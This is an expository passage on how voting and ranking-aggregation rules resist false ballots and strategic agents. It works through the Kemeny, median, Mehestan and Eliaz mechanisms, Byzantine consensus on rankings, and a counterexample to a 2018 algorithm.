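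The winner can change even when total disagreement rises only slightly. In the apartment building, a single false BAC ballot and an unlucky tie-break change the Kemeny ranking from CBA to BAC, and the winner from pipes to insulation. The total disagreement of the other eighteen agents rises from 24 to 26, or 8 percent, which is within the 12 percent bound. This total counts disagreements over pairs of plans and doesn't measure how much a household cares about any of them.

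### Breakdown points

Statisticians more often ask how many false data points it takes to move a result by a given amount. A single false value can move an average by any amount, while a median stays within the range of the true values until half the data are false. The smallest share of false data that can move an estimate without limit is called its breakdown point.

*Robust Consensus in Ranking Data Analysis* (Goibert, Calauzènes and colleagues, 2023) uses a breakdown function, which gives the smallest share of ballots that an attacker must change to move the group ranking at least a given distance. The function covers a range of finite distances because no ranking can be infinitely far from another. The required share depends heavily on how much the honest agents agree. The attacker needs to change a large share of the ballots if nearly all of the honest agents submit the same ranking,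 but a small share can be enough to reverse the Kemeny ranking completely if their rankings are spread almost evenly over all the possibilities. In one example with four options, changing less than 5 percent of the ballots reverses the order of more than half of the pairs.

That sounds worse than the ratio of 1.11 in the table for five false ballots in 100. But the two inequalities above also imply that

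d(H, K) ≤ 2 × D(H)/(n − 2t)

If five of 100 ballots are false, the group ranking can therefore move at most about 2.1 times the average distance between an honest ballot and H. A few false ballots can move the ranking far only if the honest agents disagree a great deal, in which case no ranking would have pleased them much.

Results are most vulnerable at near-ties, even when honest agents mostly agree. Goibert and colleagues studied ballots concentrated on two rankings that differ only in the order of two neighbouring options, and found that an attacker could swap those two with very few false ballots. They compare this to fake reviews, which can lift a product just above its closest competitors.

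One remedy is to allow ties in the group ranking. The Downward Merge method starts from the Kemeny ranking and merges options when the majorities between them are narrower than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of five percentage points, the building's honest ballots would tie pipes and insulation ahead of the lift, and the building would still have to choose between the two. In tests with four options, merging made the ranking much harder to break when there were near-ties, and left it hardly any further from the ballots than the Kemeny ranking. A threshold high enough to merge everything makes the ranking unbreakable but useless, because every option is tied.

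*Decentralized Ranking Aggregation via Gossip* (Le Caillec, van Elst et al., 2026) studies breakdown for Borda and for Copeland's rule, which ranks options by their pairwise wins minus losses. Both rules turn each ballot into a list of numbers and rank the options from the average. Changing a given share of the ballots can move that average by a limited distance, and the ranking stays the same if the nearest point at which it would change is further away than that. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the breakdown share. In the building the minimum is tiny, because insulation leads pipes by only 21 Borda points to 20, and one BCA agent can reverse them by submitting CBA.

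The guaranteed minimum can greatly understate how many false ballots a rule withstands. Le Caillec and colleagues simulated 3,000 agents ranking seven options, with honest ballots scattered around a common ranking and false ballots that reversed it. Both rules withstood far more false ballots than the guaranteed minimum. However, the honest agents largely agreed, which makes the result harder to move.

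After a vote, a group can also measure how vulnerable the result is to false ballots by computing the margin of victory, the smallest number of ballots that would have to change to produce a different winner. Le Caillec and colleagues note that this is easy to compute for Borda but NP-complete for Copeland. With three plans and nineteen agents, though, a program could try every possible combination of ballot changes.

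### Filtering out suspicious voters

A counter could also try to recognise false ballots and discard them, but this requires an assumption about what honest ballots look like. In *Byzantine Spectral Ranking*, Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine (2022) use the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, in which each option has a hidden weight. An honest voter comparing two options picks each with a probability proportional to its weight, so an option with weight 3 beats one with weight 1 three times in four. The counter selects pairs of options at random, asks k voters to compare each pair, and tries to recover the weights.

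Rank Centrality, a standard method, estimates each option's weight as the share of time a random walk spends there. Each move in the walk is to an option that some voters preferred to the current one, and the walk moves more often to options that more voters preferred. Byzantine voters can defeat this method just by always voting for the option with the lower weight. Datar and colleagues prove that if a fixed share of the voters do this, there are weights for which the error never shrinks towards zero, however many comparisons the counter collects.

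Their own algorithm filters the voters first. For each option, k randomly chosen voters compare it with the same d rivals, and each voter's total is the option's wins minus its losses. Honest voters all answer with the same probabilities, so their totals cluster around a common value. A voter whose total is far from the rest looks suspicious.

A Byzantine voter could hide by favouring the option against some rivals and opposing it against others. Suppose there are four evenly matched rivals, and the voter always picks the option against two of them and never against the other two. Its total is zero, which is normal. But if the algorithm reverses the signs of the last two comparisons, the total becomes four. The algorithm therefore tries all 2^d combinations of signs. For each one, it finds the median total and marks the voters whose totals are far from it. If it has marked more than a set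 number, it discards their comparisons for that option. It keeps the comparisons from smaller groups, since they can do little damage.

Trying every combination is slow, so a faster version splits the rivals into small batches. Let m be the number of options and b the ratio of the largest weight to the smallest. If honest voters outnumber Byzantine ones by a fixed margin and each pair gets enough comparisons, the faster version's relative error is, with high probability, at most

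480 × b^(5/2) × the larger of (log m)/k and √(log log m / log m)

Relative error means the length of the vector of errors divided by the length of the vector of true weights. The bound falls to zero as m grows if k grows faster than log m, but it falls extremely slowly. For a million options, the square root is still about 0.44, and the bound is at least 480 times that. Datar and colleagues calculate that with the settings used in their proof, the filter would do nothing until there were more than 10^21 options.

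They therefore used stricter settings in their experiments, where the method did work. With 200 options and 30 percent of voters always choosing the option with the lower weight, Rank Centrality produced a ranking close to random. The filter did better than Rank Centrality against all four strategies they tried. It did worst when all Byzantine voters followed the same arbitrary ranking, but its error was still about half that of Rank Centrality.

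No method can succeed once half the voters are Byzantine. If half the voters answer according to one set of weights and the other half according to a very different set, the counter cannot tell which half is honest. A method with a better than even chance of coming close to the truth, whichever half was honest, would sometimes have to return a single answer close to both sets of weights, which is impossible when they are far apart. The Kemeny bound also becomes infinite as t approaches n/2, for much the same reason.

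The filter assumes that all honest voters share one set of weights, so it treats preferences as if they were answers to a question with one correct answer. In the building, six households want pipes most and the lift least, while three want the opposite. An algorithm that looks for groups of voters deviating in the same direction may well wrongly flag the three as colluding. The Kemeny bound does not need this assumption, but its guarantee is weaker, since it limits the damage from false ballots without recovering the honest result.

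### Capping each agent's influence

Byzantine agents can be a small minority of the group but a majority of those who vote on a particular option. This easily happens when there are thousands of options, such as videos on a platform, and each agent scores only a few. If only one agent has scored a video, that agent's score is both the mean and the median, so a hostile agent can set the video's aggregate score to anything.

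In *Robust Sparse Voting*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) require that removing any one agent's ballot change an option's final score by at most a fixed amount L, a property they call Lipschitz resilience. F hostile agents can therefore move a score by at most F × L, whatever they report and however few honest agents have scored the option. The designer doesn't need to estimate t in advance.

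One way to achieve this is to choose the final score z that minimises

z²/(2L) + the sum of |z − s| over all reported scores s

The sum alone would give the ordinary median. The added term pulls the result towards zero, and each agent can move the result by at most L. If L is 0.1, a lone agent that reports a score of one million moves the result from 0 to 0.1. But the cap also limits honest agents. If five honest agents each report a score of 1, the result is only 0.5, and it takes ten to reach 1.

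Agents may also use different scales. In an example from Allouah and colleagues, all agents agree that four options are worth −2, −1, 1 and 2, but half score only the first three options and half only the last three. Rescaling each agent's scores to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 1/3 and 1 for the first group and 0, 2/3 and 1 for the second. The agents now seem to disagree about the two middle options.

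Their algorithm, Mehestan, corrects this by comparing agents on the options they have both scored. The gap between the two middle options is 2/3 on both kinds of ballot, so the agents are using the same units, but the scores from the second half of the agents are 1/3 too low. Raising them by 1/3 gives the four options scores of 0, 1/3, 1 and 4/3, which restores the true proportions. Hostile agents could exploit this process because agents are, in effect, voting on how to rescale each other's scores. Mehestan therefore caps their influence on the units, the shift and the final scores, using a limit of L/7 at each step to keep the overall effect within L.

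If all agents really do have the same preferences, and any two of them have both scored some pair of options that they rate differently, then Mehestan recovers those preferences exactly, up to a change of scale. For this guarantee, each option needs scores from at least

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest difference in value / smallest nonzero difference)²

agents. The largest difference in the example is 4 and the smallest is 1, so with L at 0.1, each option needs 1,280 scores. Halving L to get better protection doubles that number. The formula gives a number that is sufficient, and fewer may do in practice. Allouah and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid the trade-off.

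The guarantee also doesn't cover groups that disagree. The paper conjectures that no method with such a cap can always recover preferences shared by only a majority.

The tests of Mehestan used 150 simulated agents and 300 options. Honest agents each scored about 8 percent of the options, while malicious agents all submitted the same set of random scores, covering every option. With the cap L set to 0.1, Mehestan withstood the malicious agents better than without a cap, and lost only a little accuracy when there were none. When agents scored very few options, stretching each agent's scores and taking medians worked better, because too few agents had scored the same options for their scores to be compared.

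The cap applies to each agent separately, so somebody who can enter many copies of an agent can exceed it.

### Small coalitions in large groups

The Kemeny bound is for the case where the honest votes suit the attacker best, which may be rare in large groups. According to *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022), Condorcet thought in 1785 that a single voter had very little influence in a large election. Since the 1970s, researchers have tested this idea by assuming that honest votes are random.

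Suppose 10,000 honest agents each choose between A and B by tossing a fair coin. The two totals typically differ by about √10,000, or 100 votes. A coalition decides the result if it has more members than the actual difference. Ten agents can do so about 8 percent of the time, 100 agents about 68 percent of the time, and 300 agents almost always. With a million honest agents, the same chances require coalitions of 100, 1,000 and 3,000 agents, which are much smaller shares of the total.

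Procaccia and Rosenschein (2007), in *Average-Case Tractability of Manipulation in Voting via the Fraction of Manipulators*, prove that in a group of n voters, the threshold size for a manipulating coalition is √n under every scoring rule, including plurality and Borda. If two or more options are tied for the highest expected score, a coalition that grows faster than √n can almost always decide which of them wins.

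Xia and Conitzer (2008), in *Generalized scoring rules and the frequency of coalitional manipulability*, extend the analysis to nearly every rule in common use. They prove that if the coalition's size is at most proportional to n^p, where n is the number of voters and p is below 1/2, the probability that it can manipulate the result shrinks at least as fast as n^(p − 1/2).

Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz (2012) show in *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* that the probability that a coalition of size c√n controls the result rises smoothly from zero to one as c increases, as with the coin tosses. The change looks abrupt only when we measure the coalition as a share of a very large group. In experiments reported in *An Empirical Study of the Manipulability of Single Transferable Voting*, Walsh (2010) similarly found that a coalition of about √n agents could elect a randomly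 chosen candidate about half the time, and that the transition did not become sharper as n grew.

A coalition of 100 agents in 10,000 can often choose the winner, even though the Kemeny bound for 1 percent of false ballots is only 1.02, which means the coalition can increase total disagreement very little. The two results are consistent because such a small coalition can choose the winner only if the honest agents are almost evenly divided, in which case about as many of them will be disappointed either way.

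The threshold is much higher when honest agents have a clear favourite. Procaccia and Rosenschein prove that if a single option has the highest expected score, even a coalition much larger than √n can almost never change the result unless it makes up a fixed share of the group. Suppose each of 8,000 honest agents prefers A with probability 5/8, the same proportion as in the split of 50 to 30. A's expected lead is 2,000 votes, and chance typically shifts it by only about 87. A coalition of √8,000, or about 90 agents, would not change the result. Overturning it would take about 2,000 false ballots, a fifth of the total, as in the example with 100 agents. Mossel and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that every option keeps a fixed minimum chance of winning, however large the group becomes.

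How clear the favourite must be depends on the voting rule. Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, assumes that each agent holds a particular ranking with probability θ and a completely random one otherwise. The coalition contains every agent that prefers some other winner. Under plurality with four options, large groups are almost always manipulable if θ is below 20 percent and almost never if it is above. Under instant-runoff voting, another name for the single transferable vote when there is one winner, any θ above zero is enough to protect a large group. This result does not cover sabotage, because Durand's coalitions contain only agents that prefer the new winner, and a hostile agent may back any option.

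All these threshold results assume that honest agents vote independently. The square root comes from this assumption, because most independent votes cancel out. If the 10,000 agents voted in blocks of 100, as copies of the same model might, the typical difference between A and B would be 1,000 votes instead of 100. A small coalition of outsiders would then find it harder to change the result, but a fault in one model could make 100 ballots false at once.

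## Can one rule withstand both self-interested and hostile agents?

A rule can remove the incentive to lie and still leave the group exposed to a single hostile agent. Suppose the building auctions a spare parking space. The highest bidder gets it and pays the second-highest bid, so no agent can gain by bidding anything other than what the space is worth to its household. If the household that values the space most values it at $900, another household's agent can still win it by bidding $5,000, whether by mistake or out of malice. *Fault Tolerant Implementation* (Eliaz, 2002) uses this type of auction to show that giving everyone a reason to be honest doesn't guarantee a good outcome if one participant ignores it.

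Conversely, the Kemeny ranking limits the damage from false ballots, but it can still reward a household in the building for submitting BAC instead of BCA.

### One number to decide

The median provides both protections when agents choose a single number and each prefers results closer to its own ideal. Suppose five honest agents propose monthly contributions to the repair fund of $10, $12, $14, $16 and $18. The mean and the median are both $14. If two hostile agents join and each propose $1,000, the mean rises to about $296, but the median, now the fourth of seven proposals, rises only to $16.

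The median depends on how many proposals lie on each side of it, not on how far away they are. The two proposals of $1,000 therefore have the same effect as two proposals of $17. For the same reason, a self-interested agent can't gain by exaggerating. Among the original five, if the agent that wants $18 proposed $1,000, the median would stay at $14, and if it proposed $0, the median would fall to $12. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that a form of the median also stops groups of agents from gaining by lying together.

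With an even number of agents, the usual practice of taking the midpoint between the two middle proposals brings back the incentive to lie. If one agent wants $10 and another $12, the midpoint is $11, but the first agent can get $10 by proposing $8. Moulin's remedy amounts to adding an odd number of fictitious proposals, so that one proposal, real or fictitious, is always in the middle.

Hostile agents can still do harm if the honest proposals are far apart. If three honest agents want $0 and two want $100, two hostile agents can move the median from $0 to $100.

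### Several numbers at once

When agents decide several numbers together, each ballot is a point with one coordinate per issue. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the ballots. In effect, every agent pulls the result towards its ballot with the same force, however far away the ballot is, so a minority of hostile agents can't drag the result arbitrarily far, even if they collude.

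An agent can still gain by changing the direction of its pull. Suppose three agents set the budgets for gardening and cleaning. The first wants to spend nothing on either. The second wants such a large gardening budget that its pull always points toward more gardening. The third wants $10,000 for cleaning and nothing for gardening. If all three are honest, the geometric median is about $2,900 for gardening and $5,000 for cleaning. If the third agent instead asks for $15,000 for cleaning, the result is about $4,300 and $7,500. The straight-line distance between the result and what the third agent wants falls from about $5,800 to $5,000, so lying brings the result closer by a factor of about 1.15.

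El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that this factor has no upper limit in the worst case. Their extreme cases require the other ballots to fall almost on a line and the misreporting agent's true preference to be at a very specific point, so such large gains are probably rare.

They also prove a more reassuring result for large groups whose ballots come independently from a smooth distribution over at least five issues. How much an agent can gain by lying then depends on how strongly the other agents' combined pull resists a small shift of the result in each direction. If the resistance is equal in all directions, the gain shrinks to nothing as the group grows. If the strongest resistance is Λ times the weakest, the guaranteed limit on the factor by which lying can help is between (1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) and Λ. That limit is between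 1.25 and 4 when Λ is 4, and at least 5 when Λ is 100.

Resistance is weakest on the issues that polarise the group, so agents can gain by exaggerating their preferences on those issues. El-Mhamdi and colleagues warn of a vicious circle in which exaggerated ballots make the group look more polarised, which increases the incentive to exaggerate, until no other issue affects the result. They suggest rescaling the ballots before aggregating them, to reduce agents' influence on polarised issues. The right rescaling could remove the incentive to exaggerate in large groups, but it is not known whether one always exists or how to compute it.

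Another option is to take the median separately on each issue. This is strategyproof for individual agents and keeps a hostile minority from pushing the result on any issue outside the range of the honest reports. In 1984 Kim and Roush proved that, for two issues, generalised versions of this rule are the only strategyproof rules that treat all agents alike and whose result never jumps when a ballot changes slightly.

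But the combined result may be one that nobody wants. Suppose three households each want to spend the entire repair fund on a different plan:

| Household | Lift | Insulation | Pipes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Median for each plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Geometric median | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

Taking separate medians leaves the whole fund unspent. If all three households lied and asked for an equal split, they would get it, and the distance between the result and each household's ideal would fall from 1 to about 0.82. Separate medians therefore protect against agents who lie alone but not against coalitions. The median on a single scale protects against both.

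### Fault-tolerant implementation

Many decisions can't be expressed as numbers. Eliaz asks more generally what a planner can achieve when at most t of n agents are faulty, and neither the planner nor the other agents know which ones they are or how they will behave. The planner must design a procedure that always produces an outcome that is acceptable given the agents' true preferences.

In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by deviating alone. In Eliaz's fault-tolerant version, no agent can gain by deviating even if up to t of the others also deviate, whoever they are and whatever they do. With t = 0, this is an ordinary Nash equilibrium. With t = n − 1, each agent's strategy must be best whatever all the others do, as honesty is under a strategyproof rule. Eliaz also requires the outcome to remain acceptable when up to t agents deviate. The parking auction does not guarantee this.

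The building could allocate its parking space differently. Suppose every household would most like the space for itself, would otherwise want it to go to the household that values it most, and would rather leave it empty than give it to anyone else. The agents know which household values it most, but the planner doesn't. Eliaz's procedure asks each agent to name a household. With nineteen agents and at most three faulty ones, it works like this:

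- If at least 16 agents name the same household, that household gets the space.
- If exactly 15 do, it still gets the space unless the other four all name one household outside their own group, which then gets it instead.
- In most other cases the space stays empty.

If all the non-faulty agents name the right household, three faulty agents can't overrule them. A fourth agent could join the three, but they could only give the space to a household outside their group, which the fourth agent would like less. The power to overrule is still useful if a majority settles on the wrong household, because any four agents include at least one that isn't faulty and would prefer the right one.

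Eliaz proves that a similar but more abstract procedure works for any standard of acceptability that meets two conditions, provided there are at least three agents and t is less than n/2 − 1. Nineteen agents could therefore include up to eight faulty ones. First, an outcome must be acceptable if all agents, or all but one, like it at least as much as any other. Second, if a change in preferences makes an outcome unacceptable, at least one agent must now prefer some alternative that it previously ranked no higher than that outcome, and at least t other agents must also have previously ranked that alternative no higher than the outcome.

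Black's procedure fails the second condition. Suppose the profile with the extra BAC ballot reflects the households' true preferences, so insulation wins. If that household's ranking changes to BCA, pipes win, although no household likes insulation any less. Muller and Satterthwaite proved in 1977 that if agents may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the only single-winner rules that satisfy even the t = 0 version of this condition are dictatorships. Dictatorships fail once t is 1 or more. Eliaz's result is therefore useful mainly where several outcomes are acceptable or where preferences follow a known pattern, as with the parking space.

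It also assumes that the agents know each other's preferences, but agents acting for nineteen households may not know them. The agents must also agree on t, and a procedure designed for one value of t may fail for a smaller one.

### Robust equilibria

Eliaz's equilibrium rules out gains for one self-interested agent at a time, but self-interested agents may form coalitions. In *Distributed Computing Meets Game Theory*, Abraham, Dolev and colleagues (2006) therefore set separate limits on the size of a coalition, k, and the number of agents who may behave arbitrarily, t. An equilibrium is k-resilient if no member of any coalition of up to k agents can gain when the coalition deviates. It is t-immune if up to t agents can do anything without making the others worse off. A (k,t)-robust equilibrium has both properties and also prevents the t agents from helping the coalition gain.

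Two small games in a later review by Abraham, Alvisi and Halpern (2011) illustrate the difference. In the first, all agents get 1 if they all choose 0, but if exactly two choose 1, those two get 2 and the rest get nothing. If everyone is choosing 0, no agent gains by switching alone, but two agents gain by switching together. In the second, agents bargain, and each gets 2 if everyone stays. Anyone who leaves gets 1, and anyone who stays after somebody has left gets nothing. No coalition can gain by leaving, since 2 is the highest possible payoff, but if one irrational agent leaves, everyone who stays gets nothing. The review uses a slightly weaker definition of resilience, under which a coalition defeats the equilibrium only if all its members gain.

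Voting rules can rarely satisfy immunity in this strict sense. Even under the median, one false report can move the contribution away from what some household wants. Abraham and colleagues instead accept a computed result if it could have come from the true inputs with at most t of them changed. They argue that a few false inputs won't greatly affect a statistic such as a mean or median. For the mean, this is true only if the inputs are bounded, as the two proposals of $1,000 show. Their results on computing such statistics assume that agents care about who learns the correct result, so they don't cover an agent that wants to change the result in its favour.

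The theory also shows when agents can replace a trusted mediator, such as the counter in an election, by exchanging messages. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2007), in *Lower Bounds on Implementing Robust and Resilient Mediators*, give the conditions under which this is possible and prove that outside them it fails for at least some games. Here they are for nineteen agents, of which three may behave arbitrarily:

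| What the agents have | Condition | Largest coalition they can tolerate |
|---|---|---|
| Private messages | n > 3k + 3t | 3 |
| Private messages, known preferences and a punishment | n > 2k + 3t | 4 |
| Broadcast messages | n > 2k + 2t | 6 |
| Cryptography | n > k + 3t | 9 |
| Cryptography and a trusted directory of keys | n > k + t | 15 |

A punishment is a way of acting that leaves everyone worse off than cooperating would, so agents can use it as a threat. In the last three rows, an agent may still gain a small amount by deviating. With k = 0, the first condition becomes n > 3t, the limit Lamport and colleagues found for the Byzantine generals. All these results start from an equilibrium that is already robust with a mediator, so replacing a trusted vote counter with messages between agents won't fix a voting rule that rewards lying.

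Robustness may be impossible, however many agents there are, if sending a message uses any resources that agents want to save. The 2011 review gives this argument. Suppose the procedure begins with a message from agent 1 to agent 2. If agent 2 is faulty and never communicates, agent 1 could have saved those resources by not sending the message, and the result would have been the same. Robustness requires honest behaviour to be the best response to every fault, so the procedure is not robust. Agents built on language models use computation for each message, so the objection applies to them too.

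The review describes two weaker standards that real systems have met. One assumes that self-interested agents prepare for the worst that faulty agents could do. A backup system built on this assumption tolerates faults in up to a third of its members. The other standard accepts small gains from deviating, which a video-streaming system limits to 10 percent.

### Polling and auditing

*Intervention by Polling Strategic Agents* (Zhang, Parasnis and Amin, 2026) uses different defences for self-interested and hostile agents. In its model, a planner sets prices or subsidies to make a network of agents as well off as possible. For example, a government might subsidise several kinds of research by firms that benefit from each other's discoveries. The planner polls a random firm about its preferences, then follows random paths from it through the network and polls the firms where the paths end. It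 then adjusts the subsidies slightly and repeats the process with another firm.

Firms benefit from higher subsidies, so a polled firm has an incentive to distort its report. One defence is to charge the firm for the change its report causes. The charge grows with the squared distance of the new subsidies from both the current ones and the planner's starting point. If α is the step size, the firm's best report changes the subsidies by almost the same amount as an honest one, with a difference proportional to α². The honest change is proportional to α, so the distortion becomes negligible by comparison as the steps get smaller. The proof assumes that firms care only about their immediate payoff.

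Collecting payments after every report is often impractical, so the main proposal is to keep the firm uncertain about which lie would help it. The firm's position in the network determines whether it would gain by overstating or understating its preferences. The planner sends the firm several descriptions of the paths, of which only one is genuine. The decoys make overstating look harmful under one description and understating look harmful under another. A firm that judges each option by its worst case will therefore report almost truthfully. An optimistic firm may still overstate, and a firm that averages the possibilities may understate.

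Zhang and colleagues tested the decoys on 1,000 simulated agents that judged options by their worst case. In one setting with weak network effects, every agent understated its preferences when there were no decoys, and the final prices were off by 22 percent. With well-designed decoys, every agent was truthful and the error fell to 0.2 percent. The decoys still made every agent truthful when network effects were stronger. But in one such setting the error was slightly higher with decoys (8.9 percent) than without (8.6 percent), probably because stronger network effects also make the planner's estimates noisier.

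Neither defence stops a Byzantine agent, which may pay the charge or accept bad prices for itself to do harm. The planner therefore asks the agents at the ends of the random paths to act as an audit committee. They compare the polled agent's report with the effort it was already making at the initial prices. This effort is assumed to be public in the model.

Suppose a firm's report implies that it would invest 12 on its own, but it actually invests 10. Each auditor estimates how much of this investment is due to the network, using its own preferences and the number of connections along its path. If the estimates average 2, the firm would invest 8 on its own, so its report is too high by 4. The planner rejects the report if the difference exceeds a set margin.

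Individual estimates are noisy, so the margin can't be zero, and a hostile agent can still lie within it. With high probability, the remaining error in an accepted report is at most proportional to

√(ln m / B)

where m is the number of activities and B the number of auditors. Halving the error takes four times as many auditors. A lie within the margin can also distort each price adjustment in proportion to α, compared with α² under the payment scheme. Smaller steps therefore don't make it negligible compared with the honest adjustment, and the planner needs many auditors to keep it small.

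The planner can make an exact check by comparing the agent's effort with that of its immediate neighbours. But this check doesn't allow for noise, and because the neighbours are always the same, they could collude more easily than randomly chosen auditors.

The audit works because a firm's investment provides evidence of what it wants that is separate from its report. A household voting on building repairs may leave no such evidence. The guarantee also assumes that agents don't collude and that auditors calculate their estimates as instructed. Since the planner averages those estimates, a single hostile auditor could make the planner reject an honest report by sending an extreme figure.

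## Can agents agree on a ranking without a trusted counter?

The limits on what false ballots can do to a Kemeny ranking assume that one trusted counter receives every ballot. If the agents count for themselves, a Byzantine agent can send different ballots to different agents, and honest agents that apply the same rule may then find different winners. They need a procedure that gives all honest agents the same ranking, one that still respects their ballots.

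Most of the results below assume a synchronous network. Time is divided into rounds, every message arrives within its round, and the receiver knows who sent it.

### Voting pair by pair

Computer scientists have known since the early 1980s how a group can agree on a yes-or-no question. If all honest agents start with the same answer, the group decides on that answer, provided fewer than a third of the agents are dishonest (n > 3t). A ranking consists of answers to yes-or-no questions, such as whether A is above B, so the agents could run the procedure once for each pair of options.

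Majority votes on pairs of options can form a cycle even when every agent is honest. The agents could avoid this by skipping any comparison that earlier ones have already settled, as a sorting program does. That always produces a ranking, but it can be a bad one. Suppose two honest agents submit ABC, two submit CAB, and a Byzantine agent submits BCA. If the agents first compare A and B with C, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 3 to 2. They then skip comparing A with B, and the result is BCA, the Byzantine agent's own ballot. It puts B above A, although all four honest agents prefer A to B.

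Melnyk and colleagues rejected sorting for this reason and proposed Pareto-validity, a condition that rules out such results. It requires the group ranking to place A above B whenever all honest agents do. With only two options, this is the same as the usual requirement for yes-or-no questions.

A stricter condition would require the group's order of A and B to depend only on how the honest agents order those two. No procedure can guarantee this in general, because a Byzantine agent can pass for an honest one and change its ballot while the honest ballots stay the same. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, even without Byzantine agents, only a dictatorship can both respect unanimous preferences and order each pair without regard to the other options when there are three or more options.

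Pareto-validity is a weak condition when honest agents disagree. The nineteen households in the building are not unanimous about any pair of plans, so all six rankings are Pareto-valid, including those that put the lift first.

### The 2018 algorithm

Melnyk and colleagues designed an algorithm to achieve Pareto-validity without a counter. It runs for t + 1 rounds, each with a different leader, so at least one leader is honest. Each round has four steps:

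1. Every agent sends its current ranking to all the others.
2. An agent that sees the same order for a pair in at least n − t rankings proposes that order to everyone.
3. An agent that receives the same proposal from at least t + 1 agents fixes that order and rearranges its own ranking to match. At least one of those proposals must have come from an honest agent.
4. The leader sends out its ranking. Every other agent adopts it unless it contradicts an order that the agent has fixed.

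Suppose three honest agents hold BCA, CBA and CAB, and a fourth, Byzantine agent sends ABC to everyone. With n = 4 and t = 1, an agent proposes an order for a pair only if three rankings agree on it. Only "C above A" appears in three rankings, so the honest agents all propose it and fix it. If the Byzantine agent leads the first round and sends ACB, the honest agents all reject it because it puts A above C. If the agent with CBA leads the second round, they all adopt CBA, which keeps C above A.

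Agreement also lasts once the honest agents reach it. In the next round they all propose every pair in their shared ranking, so a Byzantine leader cannot make them change it.

### A counterexample

Melnyk and colleagues state that the algorithm works whenever n exceeds 3t, and Melnyk and colleagues give the same limit in the slides of their talk. A small example shows that this is wrong. Let there be four agents, of which one may be Byzantine, and let their ballots be ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC. Suppose the Byzantine agent sends the same ballot to everybody and follows every step, so that nothing in its behaviour gives it away. It could be any of the four:

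| Ballot of the Byzantine agent | Order on which the other three agree |
|---|---|
| BCDA | A above B |
| CDAB | B above C |
| DABC | C above D |
| ABCD | D above A |

The messages are the same in all four cases, so the result must be the same too. Pareto-validity requires that result to put A above B, B above C, C above D, and D above A, which no ranking can do.

The argument does not depend on how the agents count, so it rules out every other algorithm as well. Signatures don't help, because the Byzantine agent has not misreported what any other agent said. Even a trusted counter would receive the same four ballots and could not tell which was false. Choosing a ranking at random would not restore the guarantee either. Every ranking violates at least one of the four orders, so in at least one of the four cases the random choice would be wrong with a probability of at least 25 percent.

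In the algorithm, three of the four ballots support each order in the table, so every agent proposes and fixes all four orders. No agent can then rearrange its ranking to match them all.

The published proof rules out only cycles of three pairs. That would be enough if the agents proposed an order for every pair of options, because any longer cycle would then contain a cycle of three. But the four ballots split evenly on A against C and on B against D, so nobody proposes an order for those pairs. The cycle of four therefore contains no shorter cycle.

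The proof also does not rule out a cycle of three, because it assumes that a Byzantine agent supports the same pairs to every other agent. Suppose the honest ballots are ABC, BCA and CAB, and the Byzantine agent sends each honest agent a copy of that agent's own ballot. The first agent counts ABC twice and sees three rankings with A above B and three with B above C, so it proposes both orders. Similarly, the second proposes B above C and C above A, and the third proposes C above A and A above B. Two honest agents propose each order, which is enough for all the honest agents to fix it, and the three orders form a cycle.

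The written steps also contain a smaller mistake. An agent fixes an order after t + 1 proposals, but t of those may come from Byzantine agents that sent them to nobody else. The agent may then reject an honest leader whom all the others follow. The proof assumes that an agent resists the leader only on orders that at least n − t agents have proposed. At least t + 1 of those agents are honest, so an honest leader has also received their proposals and has adjusted its ranking. Requiring n − t proposals in the fourth step would correct this mistake, but it would not remove the cycles.

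### Agreeing on the ballots first

The Byzantine agent that copied each ballot succeeded only because it could show different ballots to different agents. The honest agents can prevent this by using the procedure of Lamport and colleagues to agree on one list of everybody's ballots, in which every honest agent's ballot appears as it was sent. Computer scientists call this kind of agreement interactive consistency. The honest agents then all apply the same voting rule to this list.

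With such a list, Pareto-validity becomes possible if n exceeds m × t, where m is the number of options. Call an order of two options "strong" if at least n − t ballots on the list support it. Every order on which all honest agents agree is strong. Suppose some strong orders formed a cycle. The cycle would contain at most m orders, one for each option in it. Every ballot is a ranking, so it must contradict at least one of these orders. But at most t ballots contradict any one strong order, so at most m × t ballots can contradict at least one order in the cycle. If n is larger than that, some ballot contradicts none of them, which is impossible. The strong orders therefore form no cycle, and some ranking contains them all.

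The condition is also necessary. If n is at most m × t, divide the agents into m groups of no more than t, and give each group a different rotation of the same ranking, as in the example with four agents. For each pairwise order in the cycle, only one group disagrees, and that group might be the Byzantine one. Any correct result would therefore have to contain the whole cycle, which is impossible for a ranking.

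One simple way for the agents to build a ranking is to take the option with the most first places, remove it from every ballot, and repeat. Melnyk and colleagues describe a version in which the agents run a separate agreement procedure for each position in the ranking. With a common list of ballots, the winner at each stage has more than t first places when n exceeds m × t. At least one honest agent therefore prefers the winner to every remaining option, so no option ranked below it can be one that all honest agents prefer to it.

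In the building, however, this method would put the lift first with seven first places, although ten households rank it last. The Kemeny ranking is a better choice, and it also satisfies Pareto-validity when n exceeds m × t. To see why, suppose all honest agents rank A above B, but the Kemeny ranking puts B above A with s other options between them. We could correct this simply by moving A to just above B or moving B to just below A.

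- Each move corrects the order of A and B. At least n − t ballots support the new order and at most t oppose it, so this lowers total disagreement by at least n − 2t.
- Each move also takes A or B past the s options in between. For each of these options, X, a ballot counts against both moves only if it ranks B above X and X above A. Only a Byzantine agent would submit such a ballot, so there are at most t of them, and each adds 2 to the combined cost. The other ballots add nothing overall or reduce it.

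The changes from the two moves therefore add up to at most

2st − 2(n − 2t) = 2 × [(s + 2)t − n]

Since s is at most m − 2, this is negative whenever n exceeds m × t. At least one of the moves must then reduce total disagreement, so the ranking is not the Kemeny ranking.

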